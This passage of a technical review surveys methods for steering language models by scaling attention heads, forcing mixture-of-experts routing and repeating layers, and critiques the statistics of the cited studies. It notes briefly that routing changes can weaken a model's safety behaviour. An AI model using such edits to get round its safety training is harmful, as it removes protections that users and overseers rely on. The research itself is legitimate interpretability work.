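(the head's part of the difference) · (the whole attention block's difference)

The same three heads in each model scored highly for all six traits tested, including humour, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. To check that the heads matter, the team removed high-scoring heads from Qwen one after another while still requesting the trait in the system prompt. The trait became much weaker, but removing random heads had no such effect. This is good evidence that the scores identify heads that matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the three heads, because the team also removed heads in layers 15 and 19.

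The team also measured coherence, MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and IFEval (a test of following instructions). Coherence and MMLU stayed stable during the removals, and IFEval didn't fall when the team removed the heads in layer 20. But a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that the model is unharmed. When Izawa and colleagues steered the residual stream instead, MMLU moved by less than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths that made the text incoherent.

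To strengthen a trait, they added a steering vector to the three heads and did not scale the heads' outputs. Their results therefore help locate the heads but don't show what a gain above 1 would do. All three heads were in a single layer, which may be particular to models of this size and design. In Gemma-3-12B and in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, they found similar heads spread over several layers.

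### Causal mediation

Causal mediation locates a component by changing it and measuring the change in the answer. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, extended the method from single tokens to long responses. Suppose the aim is to make a model answer in verse. The procedure is as follows:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse", and record the model's response to each.
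2. Run the prose prompt again, but replace one head's output with the output it had on the verse prompt. Researchers call this activation patching.
3. With the replacement in place, compute

   score = log P(verse response) − log P(prose response)

4. Average the score over many pairs of prompts, repeat for every head, and rank the heads.

Unlike direct attribution, the score includes everything that later layers do with the replaced output. It also takes much more compute, because each head needs its own runs. A faster version estimates the change for all heads at once by multiplying the gradient of the score with respect to each head's output by the difference between that head's two outputs. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair.

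The team tested the method on three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters, aiming to make them refuse requests, be less sycophantic or write in verse. They compared it with three other ways of choosing heads: linear probes (classifiers like those used to select neurons, but fitted to each head), removing each head in turn, and random choice. They then added steering vectors to the chosen heads. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency. The table gives the average success rate over all combinations of model, aim, steering method, strength and number of heads.

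| How the team chose the heads | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 |
| Gradient estimate of patching | 0.40 |
| Linear probes | 0.34 |
| Random choice | 0.27 |
| Removing each head in turn | 0.26 |

Choosing heads by patching clearly helps on average, and a gradient estimate that takes less compute worked as well as full patching. But these averages include many badly tuned settings, and random heads do much better at the right strength. For refusal in Qwen1.5-14B, steering a random 10% of heads reached a success rate of 94%, the same as the best result with heads chosen by the gradient estimate. Steering every head at the lowest strength also reached 94%. For sycophancy, steering a random 3% of heads reached 100%. The main benefit of choosing heads with these methods is that steering works with fewer heads and over a wider range of strengths.

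Those results also come from the same 50 prompt pairs used to choose the heads. On other datasets, the success rate was 10–30% for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse. The drop is especially large for sycophancy, which had looked easy to change on the original prompts.

A head that ranks highly under patching isn't necessarily a good one to amplify. Suppose a head carries the instruction about style to later layers. Replacing its output with the one from the verse prompt will produce verse, but doubling its output on the prose prompt will only strengthen the instruction to write prose. Removal is the test closest to scaling, because it sets the gain to 0, but in this study choosing heads by removal worked no better than choosing them at random. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used vectors throughout, so their results don't show which heads respond best to a gain.

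Better probes can also improve the choice of heads without any patching. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network for each head to compress its activations into a sequence of discrete codes, then ranks the heads by how well those codes distinguish truthful from untruthful answers. The paper steered 48 heads with added vectors and compared the results with ITI, an earlier method that ranks heads with linear probes. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama-2-7B-Chat chose the true answer 28.5% of the time without steering, 32.8% with ITI and 37.0% with REAL.

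The largest improvement in the paper, 81.5% over ITI, comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where ITI cut accuracy from 40.2% to 24.5%. REAL raised it to 44.4%, a relative gain of about 10% over the unmodified model. Zhan and colleagues also had a judge model rate how informative the free-form answers were, since a model can avoid falsehoods by giving uninformative answers. The share of informative answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 22.7% to 39.8%. Using more heads didn't always raise accuracy. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was 30.9% with one head, 40.7% with 30 and 31.4% with all 1,024.

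### Learning the gains

Gradient descent can find the locations and the gains together. Stoehr and colleagues set the gain at each location to 1 + αs, where each location has its own s and the whole model shares one α. Setting α to 1 should make the model prefer the right answer, and setting it to −1 should make it prefer the wrong one. The s values come from training on three aims:

- **Effectiveness** means that the answer flips in both directions. The loss is max(0, z_wrong − z_right + m) when α is 1, plus max(0, z_right − z_wrong + m) when α is −1. Here z is a logit and m is the margin by which the preferred answer should win.
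- **Faithfulness** means that tokens unrelated to the task keep their probabilities. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new output probabilities have moved from the original ones.
- **Minimality** means that few locations change. The loss is an L1 penalty on the s values, which leaves most gains at 1.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the three terms, and the weights matter because their aims conflict. The faithfulness term covers the whole vocabulary, including the two answers, so it penalises the change that the effectiveness term rewards.

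The team compared scalars with steering vectors in GPT-2 Small on two tasks, one with false capitals, similar to the task Yu and colleagues used, and one about who receives an object in a sentence. Each method supplied about half of the best trade-offs between effectiveness and faithfulness, but scalars supplied about 85% of those between effectiveness and minimality. Vectors did better on the training prompts, but their performance dropped more on new ones, probably because they have far more numbers to fit. These are small models and simple tasks, but the result suggests that changing the size of existing activations can sometimes do as much as adding new directions.

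The scalars in that study apply to the outputs of whole blocks at particular token positions, not to single heads. A scalar tied to a position works only for prompts with the same layout, so the team also trained a version that computes each scalar from the activation itself.

SEAL, the method of Lee and colleagues, applies the idea to heads, with one gain per head used at every position. Before learning any gains, they removed one head at a time from LongChat-7B and measured how often the model could find a number of up to five digits in a long text. Removing some heads raised or lowered accuracy by at least 20 percentage points. They then took all the heads whose removal had helped and multiplied their outputs by 0.9, which raised accuracy at 31,000 tokens from 32% to 56%.

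All the scores on this task are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 questions at each length, so the number of correct answers probably rose from 16 to 28. The paper doesn't describe using separate questions to choose the heads. Some of the 1,024 heads may have been classed as helpful or harmful by chance, so the 56% may be somewhat too high.

Learning all 1,024 gains from 50 generated examples raised accuracy at 31,000 tokens further, to 80%. Learning a separate gain for each entry of the heads' outputs raised it to 88%. Putting one worked example in the prompt gave only 50% at about the same length. LoRA also reached 80% but trained roughly 4,000 times as many parameters. The training loss, as described, has no term corresponding to faithfulness or minimality, so it doesn't discourage gains that affect other tasks.

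The main check on other abilities was MMLU, where LongChat-7B scored 42.53 before the change, 42.34 with one gain per head and 42.17 with the finer version. These losses are small, but MMLU questions are much shorter than 31,000 tokens and would not reveal damage to abilities such as summarising a long report. Gains learned for one kind of retrieval didn't always help with another. Across the three tasks tested, gains learned for finding common words helped with finding frequent words, and vice versa, but neither set helped much with tracking the values of variables.

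### Turning a competing head down

In the capitals experiment, turning down the memory head raised the share of answers taken from the prompt by 60 percentage points, while turning up the in-context head raised it by only about 12, even with a gain of 10.

Turning heads down is not always better. When Yu and colleagues tried to promote the memorised answer instead, turning the memory head up raised that answer's share only from 43% to 50%, and turning the in-context head down had a similarly small effect. They suggest that adjusting attention heads alone may not be enough, because feed-forward blocks also help to recall facts.

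The size of each head's contribution could explain much of the difference. In the 20 examples the team plotted, the largest contributions were about 10 logits on one side and 4 on the other, and memory heads stood out more. Suppose a memory head adds 3 logits in favour of Warsaw and an in-context head adds 0.5 in favour of London. Changing the memory head's gain from 1 to −0.7 moves the balance 1.7 × 3 = 5.1 logits towards London. The in-context head would need a gain of 11.2 to do the same, which would also multiply everything else it writes by 11.2.

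SEAL's results are compatible with either view. Turning down the harmful heads alone greatly improved accuracy, and also multiplying the helpful heads by 1.1 improved it further. Lee and colleagues don't describe a run in which they only turned up the helpful heads, so the two effects can't be compared. The scalars that Stoehr and colleagues learned for GPT-2 XL also combined both changes, strengthening activations at the correct name and weakening those at the other name.

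The persona study compared strengthening a trait with suppressing it in the same heads. On a 100-point scale for controlling the trait while keeping the text coherent, steering Qwen's three heads scored 100 for suppressing humour and 60.7 for producing it. The scores for invented facts were much closer, at 73.1 for suppression and 69.0 for production. Suppression was also the easier task because it moved a model that had been told to show the trait back towards its ordinary behaviour.

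None of these studies ran a fair test of turning a head up against turning its competitor down. Such a test would choose gains that shift the logit gap between the two answers by the same amount, then compare the answers and the damage to other tasks.

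## Sending tokens through chosen experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, only a few experts run for each token, so one can amplify an expert by making the router select it for more tokens or give it a larger weight in the layer's output. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the open model used for many of the results below, has 48 layers of 128 experts and runs eight per layer for each token.

### From router scores to gate weights

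A router is a matrix R with one row per expert. Multiplying the token's vector h by this matrix gives one score per expert:

r = R h

After top-k selection, which keeps the k highest-scoring experts, the model turns their scores into gate weights for mixing their outputs:

gᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / (sum of exp(rⱼ) over the k selected experts)

layer output = sum of gᵢ · Eᵢ(h) over the k selected experts

Here Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) add a fixed bias b to the target expert's score (r′ = r + b, as before).

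Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, instead force the target just above the highest score. Their method, SteerMoE, first converts each layer's scores to log-probabilities ℓ, which puts all layers on a similar scale, and then sets

ℓ′ = max(ℓ) + ε for an expert to switch on

ℓ′ = min(ℓ) − ε for an expert to switch off

where ε is a small margin such as 0.01. After either change, the model selects and mixes experts as usual.

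For example, suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, and the model runs the two with the highest scores for each token. For one token, the scores are 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.0.

| Change | Experts that run | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | 0.62 and 0.38 |
| Add 0.4 to C | A and B | 0.62 and 0.38 |
| Add 0.6 to C | A and C | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| Add 2 to C | C and A | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Add 8 to C | C and A | 0.999 and 0.001 |
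| Force C above the maximum | C and A | 0.502 and 0.498 |
| Force A below the minimum | B and C | 0.62 and 0.38 |

A bias of 0.4 has no effect because C still ranks third. At 0.6, C replaces B and supplies 40% of the output, so the effect of a bias doesn't grow smoothly from zero. Larger biases don't change which experts run, but they keep increasing C's share, and at a bias of 8, A contributes almost nothing. Forcing C above the maximum has a milder effect, since C gets about the same weight as the strongest expert the router had chosen. In the last row, C runs without being promoted because the model always runs k experts, so switching one off brings in another.

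### Choosing the experts

SteerMoE chooses experts by comparing how often they run on two contrasting sets of inputs:

Δ = (share of tokens using the expert in set 1) − (share of tokens using it in set 2)

An expert that runs on 30% of the tokens in set 1 and 18% of those in set 2 has a Δ of 0.12. To promote the behaviour in set 1, one switches on the experts with the most positive Δ and switches off those with the most negative. This is like choosing neurons by their average activations and has the same weakness, because Δ reflects every difference between the two sets, not only the behaviour.

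Fayyaz and colleagues reduced that problem when they looked for experts that make a model rely on a supplied document. They presented questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with and without their Wikipedia passages. They counted expert use only on the question's tokens, so the compared tokens were identical and only the context differed.

Promoting the document-related experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its score from 28% to 45% on a test where the documents contradict each other, and from 47% to 59% on a test where the answer is missing from the document. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scores on the same two tests rose from 74% to 88% and from 37% to 43%. The results were weaker in OLMoE, a small open model, where one of the five scores fell from 97% to 94%.

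In these tests, a faithful answer is one that follows the document even when the document is wrong. Given the statement that Google developed the iPod, Qwen3 answered Apple without steering and Google with it. Scores on the control task, MCTest, changed by at most three points in these three models. But MCTest also supplies a text to read, so it doesn't measure whether the models became worse at answering from memory. Fayyaz and colleagues also found that the same kind of routing change can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

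Two other methods use different selection rules. According to Fayyaz and colleagues, RICE amplifies the two experts whose activity is most closely tied to the markers around a model's written reasoning. It measures this with normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two events occur together with how often they would by chance. Fayyaz and colleagues object that RICE can't switch experts off and needs a model that writes such markers. C3PO instead uses reference examples to optimise the proportions in which the model mixes its experts, according to *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026).

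### Shortening a model's reasoning

Wang and colleagues applied SteerMoE's scoring rule to overthinking. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they often keep checking a result they already have. The team used GPT-5.5 to label each sentence or clause of the working as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. They then ranked experts by how much more often each one ran during a behaviour than overall.

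These associations were fairly stable. In layer 12 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, six of the ten experts most associated with each of planning, reflection and conclusion were the same across six datasets, which ranged from mathematics and code to common sense. The router scores also reflect more than vocabulary. A probe on them reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 at identifying a segment's behaviour, against 0.566 for one based on the segment's words. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and counts the six behaviours equally.

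The team then tested interventions on four open models of 26 to 120 billion parameters and four benchmarks, two in competition mathematics, one in science and one in cryptography. For each of the 16 combinations, they used development questions separate from the test to choose which experts to change and how many. The interventions shortened the output in all 16, by a median of 30.4% and a maximum of 63.3%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen experts lengthened the output in 14 of the 16 and often lowered accuracy, so the reduction depends on which experts one changes. Asking the model to be concise reduced the output by less in every case.

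Accuracy stayed the same or rose in 14 combinations and fell in two, by at most 0.5 percentage points. Both falls were on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark of about 200 questions that the team ran three times per model. Sampling error on a test this small is probably larger than half a point, so the results rule out a large loss of accuracy but not a loss of one or two points.

The successful intervention suppressed experts. Every set the team selected turned down planning experts, and they report that boosting the experts associated with a behaviour didn't reliably improve accuracy. This is therefore good evidence that the choice of experts matters, but not that promoting them makes a model reason better. Other experts took the suppressed experts' places, but the team didn't select those replacements for their function.

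On 100 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, suppressing 200 planning experts (about 3% of the model's 6,144) shortened the output by 22%. Suppressing reflection experts lengthened it by 5%. Suppressing execution experts lengthened it by 52% or, at a higher strength, lowered accuracy to 40%. Wang and colleagues explain that suppressing planning reduces repeated checking because each round begins with a plan, such as a decision to compute the result another way. Without the reflection experts, the model expresses fewer doubts but still starts new rounds.

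Two experiments on Qwen3.6 support this explanation. The model usually reached its first answer after 8% of its working. Suppressing planning experts before that point changed little, as the first answer came after 422 tokens instead of 441. Suppressing them only after that point saved as many tokens as suppressing them throughout.

The team also regenerated the text from 314 points after the first answer. With normal routing, the model first planned to try another approach in 23 cases and to wrap up in another 23. With the planning experts suppressed, it first planned to wrap up in 68 cases and to try another approach in 11. When the team lifted the suppression after a short stretch, the model was hardly more likely than usual to stop soon afterwards, so the suppression has to stay on to have much effect.

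In the cutting experiment, accuracy also reportedly rose from 84% to 97% on 100 problems. I would be cautious about that result, because the same model gained only 0.4 points on the full benchmark in the main test.

### Formats and topics

Athmaram and colleagues steered tokens along whole paths, meaning sequences of experts across layers. To build a path, they ran a few example tokens through Qwen3-30B-A3B and, at each layer, picked the expert that scored highest for the most tokens. They then added a bias of 8 to that expert's score at each steered layer. As a control, they drew one expert per layer at random and gave it the same bias.

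The team first tried to control the format of the text after a colon. A colon can introduce a type in Python code or separate hours from minutes in a clock time, and the model routes it through different experts for these uses at most layers. When the team forced a colon in code onto the clock-time path, the share of digits in the continuation rose from 0.087 to 0.792. On a random path, the share was 0.018. The paper emphasizes a ratio of 44, which compares the clock-time path with the random path; the increase over the unmodified model is about ninefold. Many of the continuations were long strings of digits rather than plausible times.

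Their second target was a topic. They built a religion path from Chinese words and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the path couldn't work by making the model repeat those words. The probability of English religion words was 7.1 times as high as on a random path, and 12.4 times as high for a second list of words not used to build the path. Yet the generated text barely changed. A money path gave a similar result, with a 3.6-fold rise in probability and no more money words in the text than on a random path.

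### Why the digits persist

Athmaram and colleagues attribute this to self-reinforcement. Once the model has written a digit, that digit becomes part of the context and makes further digits more likely. They suppose that religion words don't make further religion words more likely in the same way.

To test this, they steered only part of a 12-token continuation. Steering the first token alone raised the digit share from 0.085 to 0.21. Steering the first four raised it to 0.60, compared with 0.79 for steering all 12. Four tokens are a third of the continuation, so to reach 0.60 the model must have kept writing digits after the steering stopped. Steering that began after the fourth token still gave 0.41, so the effect doesn't depend on steering the first token.

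This supports half of the account, that digits persist once they start. The other half is still a guess, and there is a simpler explanation for the topic result. The religion path raised the total probability of religion words from about 0.12% per token to 0.83%. At that rate, 20-token continuations would contain an average of one religion word for every six continuations. At the same bias, the clock-time path gave tokens typical of clock times a probability of 45.7%. The model was therefore far more likely to write a first digit than a first religion word, so religion words could be just as self-reinforcing without anyone noticing. One could test this by inserting a single religion word into the text and measuring whether more follow, with and without the path.

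Of the nine topics tested, religion and money responded strongly, law responded weakly, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time didn't respond reliably. How rare or distinctive a topic's words were didn't predict whether it would respond. Promoting the nature path even raised religion words and lowered nature words.

### How much of the effect is gate weight

A bias of 8 is a strong intervention. It raises the target expert's gate weight to about 0.96, whereas the highest-scoring expert normally has a weight of about 0.42. It also cuts the combined weight of the other seven experts from 0.58 to 0.04, a factor of about 14.

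The target expert's weight affects the output even when its rank stays the same. With a bias of 6, the target was already the highest-scoring expert at every steered layer, but raising the bias to 8 still increased the clock-time probability from 0.139 to 0.457.

To test whether the choice of expert also matters, Athmaram and colleagues forced either the religion expert or a random one into the selected set at a range of weights. At a weight of 0.42, the religion expert raised the probability of religion words to 3.45 times that of the unmodified model. The effect on the second word list was similar in size but not statistically significant. At 0.125, an equal share for each of the eight experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts never raised the probability above its normal level. These results fit well with the team's conclusion that the expert's identity determines the direction of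 the change and its weight determines the size.

These results do not show that the model relies on the religion expert without intervention. Removing that expert at one layer, when the router had chosen it, did not reliably reduce religion words more than removing another expert. The model may compensate for the missing expert, or the expert may be able to increase religion words without being necessary to produce them.

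### Weaker results in other models

The effects were smaller or absent in models other than Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table shows the probability of religion words relative to a random path, and how many of the six topics had their own path.

| Model | Experts run per layer | Topics with their own path | Religion words relative to random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 | 7.1 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 6 | 1.3 |
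| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 4 of 60 | 3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 | 0.2 |

Athmaram and colleagues suggest that the effect of steering depends on whether a topic has its own path, but their figures don't really show this. Steering has almost no effect in OLMoE, which has six distinct paths, and a moderate effect in Qwen1.5-MoE, which has three.

For DeepSeek, they propose another reason: it has many small experts, plus shared experts that run for every token whatever the router selects, so no single expert carries a topic. But Qwen3.6 also has a shared expert, and Wang and colleagues got their largest savings with that model. Shared experts alone therefore can't block routing interventions in general, although suppressing many experts may work where promoting one per layer does not.

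Part of the difference in OLMoE comes from how it computes gate weights. Qwen3 rescales the selected weights to sum to 1. OLMoE leaves them as probabilities over all 64 experts, so the selected eight normally sum to about 0.4. The same bias raised that sum to about 0.98, which changed the mix of the experts' outputs and also more than doubled their overall weight. With this bias, the clock-time path had no effect on the share of digits. Rescaling the weights to OLMoE's usual total raised the share from 0.043 to 0.281. However, only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time, and religion words were still no more likely than in the unmodified model.

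### Are experts specialists?

Researchers disagree about how closely experts match their name, which suggests that each specializes in a subject such as biology or law. If they did specialize this way, it would be easy to choose which one to promote.

OLMoE's developers found experts that specialize in scientific writing and in code, according to Fayyaz and colleagues. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) evaluates models of many sizes, proposes a way to steer them by domain without training, and reports that this outperforms fine-tuning. But Mixtral's developers found no clear specialists for types of scientific paper and thought that syntax affected routing more than subject did. This may be because Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, so each would have to cover a lot.

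*The Expert Strikes Back* automatically interprets hundreds of experts and concludes that experts specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), rather than in whole fields of knowledge.

The main objection to all of this is geometric. The router is a matrix, so two tokens with similar vectors get similar scores:

r₁ − r₂ = R (h₁ − h₂)

Tokens therefore share experts when their vectors are close. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that we shouldn't expect closeness inside the model to match human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it. The paper still accepts that experts must differ, since duplicates would waste parameters.

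Much of the evidence is compatible with both views. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares the word "bank" in a sentence about a muddy river with the same word in one about a central bank. In the first two rounds of routing, the two uses shared only 14.3% of their combined experts. This shows that routing depends on context, but the geometric view also predicts different experts, because context changes the token's vector. The comparison also covers only one word in two sentences.

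A third position is that experts do specialise, but each in many unrelated things. *RouterInterp* (2026) calls this hypothesis superposed specialisation, in which each expert serves scattered "micro-domains", each a small part of a larger subject. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) similarly finds that single experts have mixed meanings but that the sequence of experts across layers is much more specific. In GPT-OSS-20B, tokens with the same path through nine middle layers included words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages. Some of this coherence is expected, because nine selections in a row narrow down the tokens far more than one does.

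Whether experts specialize by domain is hard to measure because the data used to train a language model has no agreed list of domains to compare the experts with. Synthetic data has known domains, but *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) notes that results from it may not carry over to real text.

I think the third position fits the intervention results best. If the clock-time experts handled only clock times, their path should have produced more valid times and fewer long strings of digits. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, chosen experts worked better than random ones, which wouldn't be expected if routing had nothing to do with function. So promoting an expert for one job probably promotes its other jobs too. Requiring a match across many layers should reduce this problem but doesn't remove it, since the nature path still promoted religion words.

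### Promoting several experts in one layer

Experts in the same layer share a fixed number of places and a fixed total of gate weight, so promoting several at once can leave each with less weight than promoting it alone. In the four-expert example, adding 8 to C alone gives it a weight of 0.999. Adding 8 to both C and D raises their scores to 9 and 8, which gives C a weight of 0.73 and D a weight of 0.27. Neither of the experts that the router originally selected then runs.

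Forcing C and D above the maximum has a similar result, with each getting exactly half. Forcing B to the same value as well would leave three experts tied for two places, and the software's tie-breaking rule would decide which two ran.

Wang and colleagues avoid the last problem by promoting at most k experts in a layer, keeping those with the strongest association. Every promoted expert then runs, but together they can still displace all the experts the router would have selected. Eight experts promoted in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B would take all eight places with a weight of 0.125 each. The router would have no influence in that layer, and every token would pass through the same experts in the same proportions. Each promoted expert might also be too weak to matter, since the religion expert had no effect at a weight of 0.125 in the experiment above.

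Even when all the promoted experts run with a reasonable weight, their outputs add together and can partly cancel. Athmaram and colleagues largely avoid these problems by promoting only one expert per layer. Neither team reports comparing the effect of promoting several experts together with the sum of their separate effects, which would be one way to measure the interference.

### Steering vectors that change the routing

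A steering vector can unintentionally change which experts run. Adding αv to the residual stream before a router changes the router's scores by αRv (ignoring normalisation). In the four-expert example, if this lowered A's score by 0.3 and raised C's by 0.8, C and A would run instead of A and B. The output text wouldn't show this, so one has to record the selected experts with and without the vector. The same applies to a gain on an attention head or a neuron in an earlier layer.

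*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that steering can be much less effective when it changes which experts the model chooses. In Mixtral, four existing steering methods succeeded 9.5% of the time on average, but 51.8% of the time when the researchers kept the model's original expert choices.

Their method removes the part of the vector that affects the router:

v′ = (I − QQᵀ) v

Here I is the identity matrix and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of R. The projection makes Rv′ = 0, so the scores at that layer don't change. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it removes at most 128 of the 2,048 dimensions, so most of a typical vector remains. However, v′ can still affect later routers after passing through other layers. RARE therefore also runs the model without steering and stores the vectors that enter selected later routers. During steering, it removes any difference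 from these stored vectors that would change the scores.

Zhang and colleagues think steering should not change the routing, because routing depends more on a request's topic than on how the model responds. They compared coding and translation requests with the same requests plus a prefix that makes the model refuse. Adding the prefix barely changed the routing, but switching between coding and translation changed it a lot.

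This doesn't necessarily conflict with the work of Fayyaz and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, who found experts for particular behaviours. A behaviour can have a small effect on routing overall and still be visible in a few experts, which is all their methods need. The size of an effect on routing also isn't a good guide to what routing can control. Topic has a large effect, yet forcing a token onto a topic's path hardly changed the text.

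Across six models, RARE raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, from 41.0% to 58.6%, compared with 42.2% for an older steering method. Much of the improvement comes from RARE's more elaborate way of computing the vector, since protecting the routing in the same way but using a simple difference of averages as the vector gave an accuracy of 46.5%.

Stable routing also does not prevent an edit from affecting other facts. When Zhang and colleagues used RARE to replace individual facts, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 96.3% of cases, up from 16.8% before steering. However, the share of neighbouring facts that the models got right fell from 85.0% to 22.9%.

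## Repeating and skipping layers

Promoting an expert changes which of several parallel blocks a token passes through. One can also repeat or skip whole layers, which changes the order in which layers run but leaves every block as it is.

### Why a second pass can work

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the next one takes in nearly the same vector, plus one correction. Repeating a block that runs from layer i to layer k gives this order:

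…, i − 1, i, …, k, i, …, k, k + 1, …

Repeating layers i through k creates only one new connection, from k back to i. On the second pass, layer i receives the output of layer k instead of layer i − 1. Skipping the block also creates one new connection, from i − 1 to k + 1. Either change can work only if the receiving layer can use the output of a layer other than the one that normally comes directly before it.

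Layers in the middle of a model can often be repeated or skipped. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs* (Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that consecutive layers make small, similar updates and that middle layers are largely interchangeable.

David Noel Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, looked for the reason in Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 64 layers. He gave it a scientific fact and a line of verse, each in English and Chinese, and compared the model's internal vectors at every layer. After he subtracted what all four had in common, the vectors grouped by language in the first few layers and by content from roughly layer 10 to layer 50, then became language-specific again near the end. Ng proposes that the middle layers share one internal format, so their output can go back in as input, while the first and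 last layers convert text into and out of that format. Four sentences are weak evidence, but the blocks he could usefully repeat were also in the middle.

### Where it fails

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) tested repeating and skipping every contiguous block of layers in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, measuring accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The best block to repeat was layers 18 to 22. Accuracy collapsed whenever the repeated or skipped block included layers from both sides of layer 6. Skipping layers past layer 25 did little harm.

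The team also turned each layer's output into token probabilities and compared them across layers. The probabilities changed sharply at layer 6 as well, which fits the idea that a layer fails on unfamiliar input. Westerhoff and colleagues point out that this is a correlation in one model on one benchmark.

Štefánik and colleagues tested the idea more directly with a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They collected 419 pairs of routes, where a route is the sequence in which the layers run. Both routes in a pair were for the same problem, contained a repeat and used the same number of layer runs, but only one gave the right answer. In 69% of pairs, the failed route's final vector pointed further from the directions that the last stage normally receives than the successful route's did. The vector's length made no clear difference, which is expected if normalisation removes differences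 in length. Unfamiliar input therefore seems to be one cause of failure, but 69% is too close to 50% for it to be the only one.

In the same model, one extra pass through a block preserved accuracy, but further passes destroyed it. Štefánik and colleagues found that the vector keeps growing along one main direction as the block repeats, rather than settling. If each pass multiplied that part of the vector by 1.5, it would reach 2.25 times its original size after one extra pass and 7.6 times after four extra passes. Normalisation would then leave little of the rest of the vector.

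### Seven layers of Qwen2-72B

In mid-2024, Ng repeated a block of seven middle layers in Qwen2-72B without changing any weights. The resulting model took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. He explained the method in two blog posts in March 2026. He had used two gaming graphics cards to search for the best block, testing on hard arithmetic questions and EQ-Bench, which measures how well a model judges emotions in social situations. The search didn't use the leaderboard's benchmarks, so the ranking was a kind of held-out test. But the rank also depends on the other entries and on how good the model was before the change.

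Ng's second post shows the size of the effect more clearly. He scored every possible block of Qwen3.5-27B on 16 arithmetic questions and 16 EQ-Bench scenarios. Repeating layers 24 to 34 gave the largest combined gain, 0.120 in arithmetic and 0.090 on EQ-Bench, on scales from 0 to 1. He measured about 3,000 combinations of blocks, used a statistical model to rank two million more, and then retested the 397 leading candidates on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 scenarios. Only four were the best for their size, and each was a single unbroken block.

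| Layers repeated | Increase in model size | Arithmetic | EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.6% | +0.018 | +0.095 |
| 31 to 33 | 4.7% | +0.021 | +0.097 |
| 30 to 34 | 7.8% | +0.028 | +0.098 |
| 26 to 33 | 12.5% | +0.028 | +0.101 |

The gains in arithmetic are much smaller on the larger test than in the search. No larger candidate made the list, so if Ng ranked candidates by the sum of the two scores, the search's winner, which repeats layers 24 to 34, gained at most 0.129 in total on the larger test, down from 0.210 in the search. Such a fall is normal for the top scorer on a handful of questions. The four finalists' scores may still be slightly high, since Ng picked them using the larger test.

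Ng takes his results as evidence that reasoning happens in circuits, groups of layers that have to run as a whole. In Qwen2-72B, repeating a single layer almost never helped. But in Qwen3.5-27B, repeating layer 33 alone gave 87% of the combined gain from the best block, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

Besides the extra computing time, a repeated layer needs extra memory to store the keys and values that each pass computes for attention.

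### What 50 questions can show

A hobbyist, xlayn, replicated Ng's method on other models. In *LLM Circuit Finder*, xlayn repeated layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B and reported large gains in logical deduction and on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with no loss on any of the tests, which had 50 questions each.

A 95% interval shows how far sampling luck could have moved a score. For a proportion p from n questions, the Wilson interval is

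(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Test | Before | 95% interval | After | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 0.22 | 0.13 to 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.63 to 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 0.48 | 0.35 to 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.76 |

The intervals for logical deduction are far apart, so sampling luck can't explain that rise, but it doesn't show that the model reasons better. The task is multiple choice with three to seven options, so the unmodified model's score of 0.22 is about what guessing would give, which is surprisingly low for a model of this size. The unmodified model may have been able to solve more of the problems but failed to give its answers in the form the scoring program expected.

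The GSM8K intervals overlap, so the result is unclear. Overlap doesn't prove that nothing changed, especially if both versions of the model answered the same questions. In that case, it is useful to count how many answers changed in each direction. If eight wrong answers became right and no right answers became wrong, an exact test would give p = 0.008. If 14 became right and six became wrong, the scores would be the same but p would be 0.12.

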